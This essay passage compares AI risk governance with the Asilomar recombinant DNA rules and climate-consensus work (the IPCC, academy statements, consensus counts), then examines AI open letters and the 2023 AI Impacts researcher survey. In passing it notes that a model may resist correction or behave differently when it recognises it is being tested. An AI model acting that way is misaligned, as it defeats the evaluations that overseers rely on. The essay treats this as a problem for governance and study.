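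Nearly all scientists seem to have respected the 2015 position, but it could not be enforced against one who didn't. NIH had more power in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad without permission. NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years. The punishment came after the treatment, as it did with He, but other American researchers knew that NIH could do the same to them.

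In February 2025 about 300 people marked the conference's 50th anniversary with another meeting at Asilomar. This time the programme included biological weapons, AI in biology and synthetic cells. The participants produced a collection of appeals but no rules like those of 1975. The broader guest list and agenda answered the old criticism that the first meeting was too narrow, but probably made it harder to agree on a single text.

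### How good a model for AI?

The recombinant DNA case most resembles AI at its beginning, when researchers in the field noticed a danger before it had hurt anyone, said openly that they couldn't estimate it, and asked for time. Their graded containment is also useful, and Anthropic drew on laboratory biosafety levels when it designed safety levels for its models. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, asked how anyone could learn whether a risk was real without experimenting and taking minimal risk. AI developers have the same difficulty, since they can't fully test a model before building it.

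The pause itself is harder to copy. It covered two types of experiment for seven months, and the rest of biology carried on. The March 2023 pause letter asked companies to stop work on their main product. The main obstacle is competition. Only a few companies can train the largest models, far fewer than the laboratories represented at Asilomar, but they compete for customers and investors, and some of them are in rival countries. Biologists competed too, though mostly for credit, and a delay that applied to everyone did them little harm.

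NIH could also enforce its rules without a law because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research. AI companies mostly pay for their own research. The scientific societies could defeat Kennedy's bill in 1977 without leaving the research unregulated, because NIH's rules remained in force. If an AI society helped to defeat a law, there might be no other rules to fall back on. Some AI companies might even want a law. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, biotechnology firms around Boston came to prefer following known regulations to evading them.

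The largest difference between recombinant DNA and AI is probably in what tests can show. Researchers fed K-12 to volunteers to see whether it survived in the gut, and because the strain was stable, the results still applied the following year. Researchers can test whether an AI model resists correction, but the result covers only that model, and its successor may be far more capable. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Good results on today's models would therefore not justify relaxing the rules for later ones in the way that the Falmouth findings justified relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA.

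An agreement among AI researchers would be easier to enforce than one on embryo editing in one respect. He Jiankui could work in a small laboratory without attracting attention, but training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. A government could inspect those data centres, at least until smaller machines could do the same work. It would also need to decide in advance how the rules could change. NIH's 1976 rules included no procedure for revising them, and replacing them took two and a half years, even though most of the experts wanted them relaxed.

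## Climate change and the measurement of scientific agreement

Biologists could check most of their fears about recombinant DNA within a few years, but climate scientists had to warn governments about something that might not be noticeable for decades. Academies, societies and a panel of governments therefore worked hard to establish what scientists agreed on. Other researchers then measured the extent of this agreement, and psychologists tested whether hearing about it changed people's minds.

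### Nine scientists and one question

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the studies that predicted warming from carbon dioxide. Nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney of MIT, met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues asked how much the world would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They did not forecast how much coal and oil people would burn, because they didn't consider themselves competent to do so.

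Scientists already knew much of the answer. Carbon dioxide had risen from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. Physicists could calculate that doubling the concentration would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre of the globe. The group trusted that figure to within 25%, partly because researchers had tested the methods against laboratory measurements. On its own, this heating would warm the planet by only about 1°C, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat and adds to the warming.

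The group then looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. The more realistic computer models predicted warming of between 2°C and 3.5°C. Charney and colleagues estimated about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They admitted that they couldn't predict the effects in particular regions. They also thought the oceans might absorb heat for decades and hide the problem until a large change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board responsible for the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

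The estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still put the most likely figure at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The nine people who made the estimate could get that close in five days because they had a measured quantity, well-tested physics and a question that left out politics and economics.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and its members are governments. Every few years it reviews what scientists have published on climate change, but it does no research of its own.

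Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report, and they and observer organisations nominate authors. Governments also elect the scientists on the IPCC's bureau, which chooses authors from the nominees. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 other contributors for the 2013 volume on the physical science.

The drafts go through three rounds of comments. Outside experts comment on the first draft. An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally allowed eight weeks for this round. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, and governments comment on the short Summary for Policymakers. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in the drafting and check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. According to the IPCC (2024), they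 must also ensure that the text reflects "genuine controversies".

At the end, government delegates must agree on the summary's wording line by line. Lead authors attend so they can object to anything the chapters don't support. The chapters go through a lighter process called acceptance. According to an IPCC factsheet on approving reports, governments that accept a chapter agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. After that, authors can make only small corrections and changes that keep the chapter consistent with the summary.

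This gives governments far more influence than the National Academies allow a sponsor, who can't ask for changes at all. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, traces government influence from the election of the bureau through the outline, the nominations and the reviews. Governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session starts. The line-by-line session probably makes some sentences weaker than the evidence justifies. But oil exporters and low-lying island states have both accepted every sentence, so neither can easily dismiss the summary later as somebody else's opinion.

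The IPCC also gives ordinary words fixed meanings. Authors use these terms for the probability that a finding is true:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, shows how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Authors can therefore report that experts agree but have little evidence, or that many studies have conflicting results. The numbers still rest partly on judgment, but readers can compare them across reports. In 2001 the IPCC thought it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Its rating for the human share rose to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely", meaning at least 95%, in 2013.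 In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

The IPCC's 2007 report included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong but got through every round of review. The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by national science academies, to examine its procedures, and changed some of them after the Council reported in August 2010.

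### What the academies added

Because the IPCC was already assessing the science, academies had little new to say about it, but they could vouch for it. In March 2001 President Bush withdrew the United States from the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, and gave "incomplete" knowledge as one reason. Fellows of the Royal Society asked how it would respond. The Society organised a joint statement, according to its message to fellows. David Green, the chairman of an Australian greenhouse science committee, passed that message on to Australian parliamentarians.

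Sixteen academies, including those of China, Brazil, Ireland and Indonesia, signed the Royal Society's *The Science of Climate Change* that May. They called the IPCC the world's most reliable source on the subject, endorsed "its method of achieving this consensus", and urged governments to ratify the Kyoto Protocol as a small but essential first step. The US academy did not sign, but its own report, written in response to questions from the White House, found that the IPCC's conclusion on the causes of recent warming accurately reflected scientists' thinking.

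In June 2005 the US academy did join a statement, along with the academies of the other G8 countries and of Brazil, China and India. Before a summit in Scotland, the eleven academies asked world leaders to acknowledge the threat and take cost-effective steps to cut emissions, according to the Royal Society's *Global response to climate change* (2005). They didn't ask anyone to ratify Kyoto. The Royal Society's president, Robert May, was blunter in the press release, *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies* (2005), calling US policy "misguided" and accusing the Bush administration of refusing its own academy's advice.

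Two days later Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told a US senator that he was "very dismayed". His academy had not seen the press release beforehand, and he thought it misrepresented both the joint statement and the 1992 report that May had quoted. The academies had taken longer than planned to agree on the statement's wording, and May's interpretation partly undid that work.

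### From "stuck to the science" to who should pay

The Council of the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a large society of earth and space scientists, unanimously adopted its first climate statement in December 1998, after asking members for comments. *AGU Adopts Position Statement on Climate Change and Greenhouse Gases* (1999), a report from the American Institute of Physics, describes the press conference. Reporters kept asking which policies the scientists wanted, but they would not pick any. One said that they had "stuck to the science", though the statement went slightly further by declaring that scientific uncertainty did not justify inaction. Within hours, Vice President Al Gore was using the statement to promote nearly $1.8 billion of research and other programmes and $3.6 billion in tax incentives.

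AGU reviews its statements every few years. By 2019, according to AGU (2019), its drafting panels were considering hundreds of members' comments before the Council and the board voted. The title of the 2019 statement referred to a "climate crisis". The latest version, *Position Statement on Climate Change* (September 2024), assigns greater financial responsibility to those who have historically emitted the most and encourages scientists to be allies of social movements.

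Geophysicists can say who emitted what, but they have no special knowledge of who ought to pay, and the 1998 committee would almost certainly have left that question out. The society's members may well agree with the newer text, which cites the IPCC for many of its claims about unequal harm. But a politician who dislikes the paragraph on payment can now use it as an excuse to dismiss the physics.

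Members who disagreed with a society's position could sometimes publish their dissent. Roger Pielke Sr, an atmospheric scientist on AGU's 2013 drafting panel, accepted that people have a significant effect on climate but thought the society needed to be more careful about what was still uncertain. A dissenter on a National Academies committee could have published such an objection in the committee's report, but Pielke's essay, *AGU Statement on Climate Change*, appeared on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog (2013).

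In 2009, 160 physicists asked the American Physical Society to change its climate change statement, which called the evidence for warming "incontrovertible". Physics World's *APS rejects plea to alter stance on climate change* (2009) reports that the society "overwhelmingly rejected" the request on the advice of a six-person committee. But in April 2010 its council added a commentary to the statement. Physics Today reported that the commentary was 743 words long and the statement 159.

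The Royal Society went further and published a new guide to climate change in autumn 2010. The Guardian's *UK Royal Society revives confusion as US concludes climate change certainty* reported that year that 43 scientists had prompted the society to rethink its public guidance. Almost as many people, 42, signed the first letter to Paul Nurse about AI. It is presumably easier to persuade a society to qualify an existing text than to adopt a new one.

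### The petroleum geologists

One scientific society, the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG), openly disagreed. In 1999 it declared that projected warming would "fall well within documented natural variations in past climate" and gave this as a reason to oppose curbs on carbon. AAPG Explorer's *Members can view climate card online* quotes the statement.

Lee Gerhard, who had helped to lead the work behind it, defended the process in AAPG's *Committee to study climate fact sheet*. The association had held two public panels with speakers on both sides, including Richard Lindzen, whom Charney's group had consulted in 1979. A study group then worked for a year, and a committee drafted the text before the executive approved it. Gerhard believed that no other society had done as much research. He may have been right, but the result was still wrong, or at least irrelevant. Climates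 varied enormously before there were any cities or farms to damage, and past natural warming doesn't show what is warming the planet now.

Members of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) protested after it gave a journalism award to Michael Crichton, whose novel *State of Fear* presents global warming as largely a scare. In January 2007 the association's president appointed seven people to write a new climate statement. AAPG Explorer's *Climate cools with revised statements* reports that the association posted a draft for 30 days and received 93 comments covering the full range of opinion. In the version its executive approved that July, the association acknowledged that members were divided over how much human emissions affected temperatures.

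In *More on statements by scientific organizations*, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who blogged for Grist, saw the episode as a natural experiment. Sceptics often argue that a clique of activists writes societies' statements. If so, he reasoned, members should object when the text doesn't match their views, and here they did. The lack of a successful revolt in other societies would then suggest that their members mostly agreed with the statements. The argument has some force, but the 1999 text lasted almost eight years before anyone replaced it, so a statement only somewhat stronger than members' views might last indefinitely.

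The association then retreated from the subject. In November 2009 its leaders discussed whether to keep a committee on climate. According to the president's account on the AAPG website, they asked, "Will taking a stand help us find oil and gas?" and whether it would create or save jobs in petroleum geology. They answered no to both and closed the committee. The president also had a better reason, which was that petroleum geologists have no particular expertise on the atmosphere.

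A 2019 poll reported by AAPG (2020) drew 3,226 replies, perhaps 9% of the membership, so it can't show much about the other members. Of those who answered, 55% wanted some kind of climate statement. Researchers could identify a clear opinion on the causes of warming in only 324 of the comments, and 183 of those rejected or doubted a human cause. The statement that followed reflected advice from the association's Corporate Advisory Board as well as from members, according to AAPG Explorer's *Announcing the AAPG climate statement*. It takes no position on what causes warming. A later president reprinted the text in AAPG Explorer's *AAPG's Position on Climate Change?* while explaining that the association had no overall climate policy statement because it couldn't make everyone happy.

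The questions of 2009 are direct evidence that the petroleum industry's interests affected whether the association spoke, but weaker evidence about what individual members believed. Geologists study a record full of natural climate change, and few of them work on the present atmosphere, so many might have doubted the IPCC without any pressure from an employer. The association's history does show that when most of a society's members depend on one industry, the society may avoid a subject without having to suppress anything. A question that could put members out of work also divides them, and the easiest response is to declare the subject outside the society's competence. An AI society with many members at AI companies could do the same without anyone acting in bad faith.

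### Counting papers and people

Societies' statements couldn't show how many scientists agreed, and opponents of climate policy kept claiming that the field was split. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes tried to measure agreement by sorting 928 abstracts, published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003, into six categories. About 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus, and none rejected it. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

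Benny Peiser, a social anthropologist, searched the same database as Oreskes and reported several abstracts that rejected the consensus. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, he later withdrew the criticism because the papers he cited turned out to endorse the consensus or to be reviews. Oreskes's paper had made the search harder to repeat by giving the search term as "climate change" when she had used "global climate change". Science published a correction, *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), seven weeks after the paper.

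The more serious objection is to the word "implicitly", because a biologist can write a paper on how warming might affect frogs without having any opinion on what causes warming. Oreskes admitted this in the essay and gave a longer account in a book chapter, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*.

Later researchers tried to avoid the problem. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists directly in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. William Anderegg and colleagues ranked 1,372 researchers by how much they had published on climate. John Cook, the founder of Skeptical Science, had volunteers rate nearly 12,000 abstracts, and Mark Lynas and colleagues sampled newer papers.

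| Study | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | 928 abstracts | 75% accepted, none rejected |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | Survey of 3,146 earth scientists | 82% saw human activity as a significant factor; 75 of 77 active climate specialists did |
| Anderegg and colleagues, 2010 | 1,372 researchers | 97–98% of those who published most accepted the IPCC's main conclusions |
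| Cook and colleagues, 2013 | 11,944 abstracts | 97% of those that took a position endorsed a human cause |
| Lynas and colleagues, 2021 | 3,000 papers | 4 were sceptical |

The 97% figure has several sources, and each is weaker than the figure's fame suggests. Doran and Zimmerman's version rests on 77 people, and calling human activity "a significant factor" is a much weaker claim than calling it the main cause. Only about 31% of the scientists they approached replied. Anderegg's team drew many of its names from public declarations for and against climate policy. In *What do climate scientists think?*, Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig (2010) described the team's paper as an attempt to assess the credibility of people who had made such declarations, so it is weaker evidence about scientists who had kept quiet.

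About two-thirds of the abstracts in Cook's study took no position. Critics complained that he had left these out of the calculation and that very few abstracts explicitly blamed people for most of the warming. Cook replied that scientists don't restate what their readers already accept, just as astronomers don't keep mentioning that the Earth goes round the Sun. He had also asked authors to rate their own papers, and among the papers rated as taking a position, 97% endorsed human-caused warming, the same share as among the abstracts. The authors' ratings are the more convincing part of the study, because the volunteers who rated the abstracts came from a website with a clear view on the subject.

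The methods have different flaws but give similar results. Even a harsh critic would struggle to put agreement among climate specialists much below 90%. Agreement also rose with expertise in Doran and Zimmerman's survey. Only 47% of the economic geologists, who look for ore and oil, and 64% of the meteorologists saw a significant human role. Most meteorologists don't work for oil companies, so employers can't fully explain why some earth scientists were more doubtful than climate specialists.

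### Does hearing about it change minds?

When Doran and Zimmerman wrote, only 47% of Americans thought climate scientists agreed that human activity was a major cause of warming. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed a "gateway belief" model, in which someone who learns how widely scientists agree becomes more convinced that warming is real, human-caused and worrying, and then more willing to support action against it.

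In 2015, Van der Linden's team tested whether telling people about scientific agreement on climate change alters their beliefs. Most of the 1,104 Americans in the study read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening, and a control group read nothing about it. Those who read the message raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Their other beliefs about climate change changed by a few points at most on a 100-point scale.

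Dan Kahan of Yale reanalysed the data and argued that the last steps of the model were an illusion. People who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The researchers had shown that these opinions were correlated with estimates of agreement, but they had randomised only who read the message, not the beliefs in the middle of the chain. Van der Linden replied that small indirect effects need large samples to detect, and his team reported them in a second experiment with more than 6,000 people.

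In 2024, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues published *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, a much broader test of similar messages on 10,527 people recruited online. The message reduced misperceptions of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so about 68% of readers would judge the agreement more accurately than the average person who hadn't seen it. The effects on beliefs and worry were below 0.1 standard deviations. An effect that small would put only about 53% of readers above the average of people who hadn't seen the message, and 50% would mean no effect. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

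Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues also tested a message adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, but it worked no better than the plain one. The messages did not polarise people. They worked better on people with right-leaning views and on those who trusted climate scientists less, apparently because these groups had underestimated the agreement most. Zhang found the opposite when Nature endorsed Joe Biden. The contrast suggests that a society loses less by reporting what its members think than by telling the public whom to vote for.

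A 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate, genetically modified food and vaccines similarly found that messages about scientific agreement had a solid effect on perceived agreement and a small one on belief. So Kahan was right that one message barely changes support for action, though it does have some effect, as van der Linden argued. Nobody has run an experiment in which people hear the message from many institutions for 20 years, which is closer to what happened with climate. A small shift across a whole population could also matter in a close vote.

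Governments do not always act on agreement among scientific societies. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and well-being, although nearly every relevant US society had been on record about climate change for over 20 years. The American Meteorological Society replied in *A Response to the Decision to Rescind EPA's 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the finding had been correct.

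### What AI lacked at the start

When AAAI's panel met in 2009, AI researchers had nothing like the carbon dioxide record. They could measure computing power or test scores, but nobody had shown that these measures tracked danger. Capabilities have become much easier to measure since then, and the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society relied on such measurements. There is still no accepted measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

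They also had no theory for predicting consequences from measurements. Charney's group could calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would add 4 watts per square metre of heating, and then estimate the resulting rise in temperature. Conitzer and Russell's argument about wrong objectives is qualitative, and nobody can use it to calculate a probability from a model's test results. Two careful people can accept every step of the argument and still give estimates of the risk that differ a hundredfold, and neither can show that the other made a mistake.

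Deciding who counts as an expert is harder still. Doran and Zimmerman classed people as climate specialists if more than half of their recent papers were about climate change, and most people thought this was fair. A similar rule for AI would pick out either the people who build the systems, who have money at stake, or the people who publish on loss of control, many of whom entered the field because they were worried. Researchers who survey the AI field have mostly avoided this choice by asking everyone who publishes at the main conferences, including many who have never studied AI risk. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report partly on the IPCC's model, but there was no settled rule for choosing its experts either.

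The order of events may matter as much as the gaps. The literature counts came 25 years after Charney's report, once anyone could check the physics, and the 97% figure carried weight because scientists had solid evidence to agree about. For AI, the polls and declarations have come first. They can show how many researchers are worried, but a doubter can reasonably ask what the worry is based on, and the answer will more often be an argument than a measurement.

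## Open letters and surveys of AI researchers

The main societies have said so little about loss of control that most public claims about what AI experts think come from open letters and surveys. People who sign an open letter speak only for themselves, while a survey puts the same questions to a defined group and counts the answers. Journalists often treat both as the view of the whole field, although readers can't tell from a letter how many people would refuse to sign it, or from a survey what the people who ignored it think.

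### Two letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organised the pause letter of March 2023. The signers wanted developers and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, so that systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't quickly agree to pause.

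According to Fortune (2023), the first 1,100 or so signers of the pause letter included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A pause would probably have set those two companies back much less than OpenAI, which had built GPT-4. Someone shared the letter on social media too early, and others maliciously added false names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) replied that it had improved its signature checks and that it didn't think full consensus on such hard questions was possible.

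More than 31,000 people eventually signed the AI pause letter. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter made headlines but did not affect the industry's pace.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show publicly how many experts took those risks seriously. According to the news site TechYes, the organisers kept the sentence short to avoid disagreement among the signers.

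More than 350 people initially signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's methods, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009, also signed. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed every signature by email or in person, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

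The statement is so short that someone who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone can sign it, and so can someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, which still works out at about eight million deaths on average. A signature therefore shows that a person thinks the risk deserves serious attention, but not how large they think it is or what they want governments to do. The organisers went too far when they wrote in the press release that the signers were "establishing" extinction as one of the world's most important problems, because the signatures show only that the signers think it is one.

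### Letters with demands, 2025 and 2026

Later organisers made stronger demands. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including 10 Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. On 22 October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and keep it under control.

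*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Institute's press release, lists an unusual mixture of signers, including Hinton, Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. None of the three chief executives who signed in 2023 is on that list, though two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The number of signers has since passed 134,000, so the count now measures public support more than expert opinion.

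The Institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone outside that 5% as an opponent, including people who were unsure.

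The economists' statement of July 2026, "We Must Act Now", came from individuals partly because the American Economic Association's by-laws keep it from taking positions on such questions. According to the summary in *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large job losses among the risks. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building the institutions to steer that transformation.

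The word "may" helped people with different forecasts sign the same warning. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, signed a text that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford had helped to organise, although Brynjolfsson had said he was puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections. A month earlier, a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists had found that eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. The sample was tiny, but it gives a better idea of the disagreement than 200 signatures do.

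The press also overstated the economists' role. KSAT (2026) ran the headline *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact*, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's count of more than 200 included both economists and AI researchers. One organiser, Anton Korinek, was on leave at Anthropic. UVA Darden (2026), part of the university where he teaches, described the text as the view of its individual signers and one contribution to an unsettled debate.

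Two weeks later, staff of the AI companies issued their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the first signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the number of signers later reached 1,386. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for slowing down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and some signers' comments show why it had to be. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the plan would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

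On 12 September Dario Amodei took up nearly the same phrase in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, in posts of a sentence or two. Berkowitz adds that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he was among the first to sign the pause letter in 2023. Days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

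This was a striking change, but the four men had endorsed a direction without agreeing on a text, so it was not an open letter. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed to be worked out. Within weeks, several companies signed a White House accord of voluntary measures with no formal means of enforcement.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, led by Hinton and Bengio, replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep such systems off external networks. Their concern was narrower than extinction, and their demands were the most specific of any letter since the pause letter. Yann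 LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

### Who could certify a scientific consensus?

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. A government could test public support with a vote or a poll, but nobody has the job of determining whether scientists agree. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree or who announces the result.

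A survey would be the fastest way to gauge agreement but also the easiest to manipulate, because small changes of wording can double the estimates respondents give, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers found. An academy or a society could adopt a declaration, but AAAI has never taken a position on loss of control, and any academy of leading scientists now includes people who build AI systems. Governments could also appoint reviewers. The closest example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), found too little evidence to determine how today's capabilities would develop into a risk of losing control, so it could not have certified AI as either safe or dangerous.

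Scientists might agree that a particular design is safe, but whether superintelligence "will be done safely" also depends on the company that builds it, its rivals and its government, and AI researchers know no more about those than anyone else. Stuart Russell offered a more workable reading in the press release, describing the statement as "a proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator that a specific system is safe, as drug companies do with their drugs, and nobody would need to measure agreement among scientists.

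If governments want a consensus, they should settle the rules for judging it before anyone has a system to approve. The ban stays in place as long as experts disagree. The signers intended this, and it is defensible for a danger of this size, but it gives great power to whoever decides who counts as an expert. A committee could examine a system's design and publish its reasons, and a poll of a wider group, chosen in advance, could then show whether other scientists accepted them.

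### The survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those, 2,778 (15%) replied during the two weeks the survey was open in October 2023. The researchers offered everyone $50 to take part because a pilot had shown that this raised the response rate.

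To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to random subsets. They asked about extinction in three ways, and each person saw only one:

| What respondents gave a probability for | People asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
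| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. But its median was 10%, twice the 5% for the first, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in the means. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Different people answered each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but either figure, when quoted as the view of the field, partly reflects how the question was worded.

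Other differences in wording changed the answers even more. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Respondents asked for the year by which human-level AI would be as likely as not gave answers equivalent to a wait of 17 years, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34. In a related study of college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues thought AI researchers were less vulnerable to this effect because of their quantitative training.

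Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. Some later writers mistakenly report that this share thought the risk was above 10%, but many respondents presumably answered exactly 10%, because people like round numbers.

About 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. Respondents were divided on the pace of AI progress over the next five years, as 38% would have felt most optimistic with faster progress and 35% with slower progress.

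AI Impacts had asked the first two extinction questions in 2022, before ChatGPT and the two famous open letters of 2023. When it repeated them a year later, after the letters, both medians were the same, the first mean had risen from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the second had fallen from 20.5% to 19.4%. This rough comparison suggests that the letters did little to change researchers' estimates, whatever their effect on politicians and the public.

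### How much could non-response matter?

If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey overstated the field's concern. Simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 researchers and 15% reply. Of those 1,500 people, 600, or 40%, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Call them worried. The share of the whole group that is worried is then:

0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × (the worried share among people who didn't reply)

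If the 8,500 people who did not respond hold the same views as those who did, 40% of all 10,000 are worried. If only 20% of the nonrespondents are worried, that adds 1,700 people, for a total of 2,300, or 23%.

| Worried among those who didn't reply | Worried in the whole group | Reply rate of the worried | Reply rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 12% | 17% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
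| 30% | 31.5% | 19% | 13% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 12% |

When 15% of the people surveyed reply, the error from nonresponse is 0.85 times the gap between those who replied and those who didn't, so a 20-point gap shifts the result by 17 points. Surveying more people wouldn't reduce this error, but a higher response rate would. With 60% replying, the same gap would shift the result by 8 points. The margin of error that newspapers print covers only sampling error, which is about 2.5 points for 1,500 answers, and leaves out the larger error from nonresponse.

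The last two columns help readers judge which row is realistic. For the true figure to be as low as 23%, worried researchers would have to be more than twice as likely to reply as their colleagues. Grace and colleagues made that less likely by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and paying people who had no interest in the subject. They also checked for bias and found none that would change the results much. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because they can't reveal the opinions of people who never answered.

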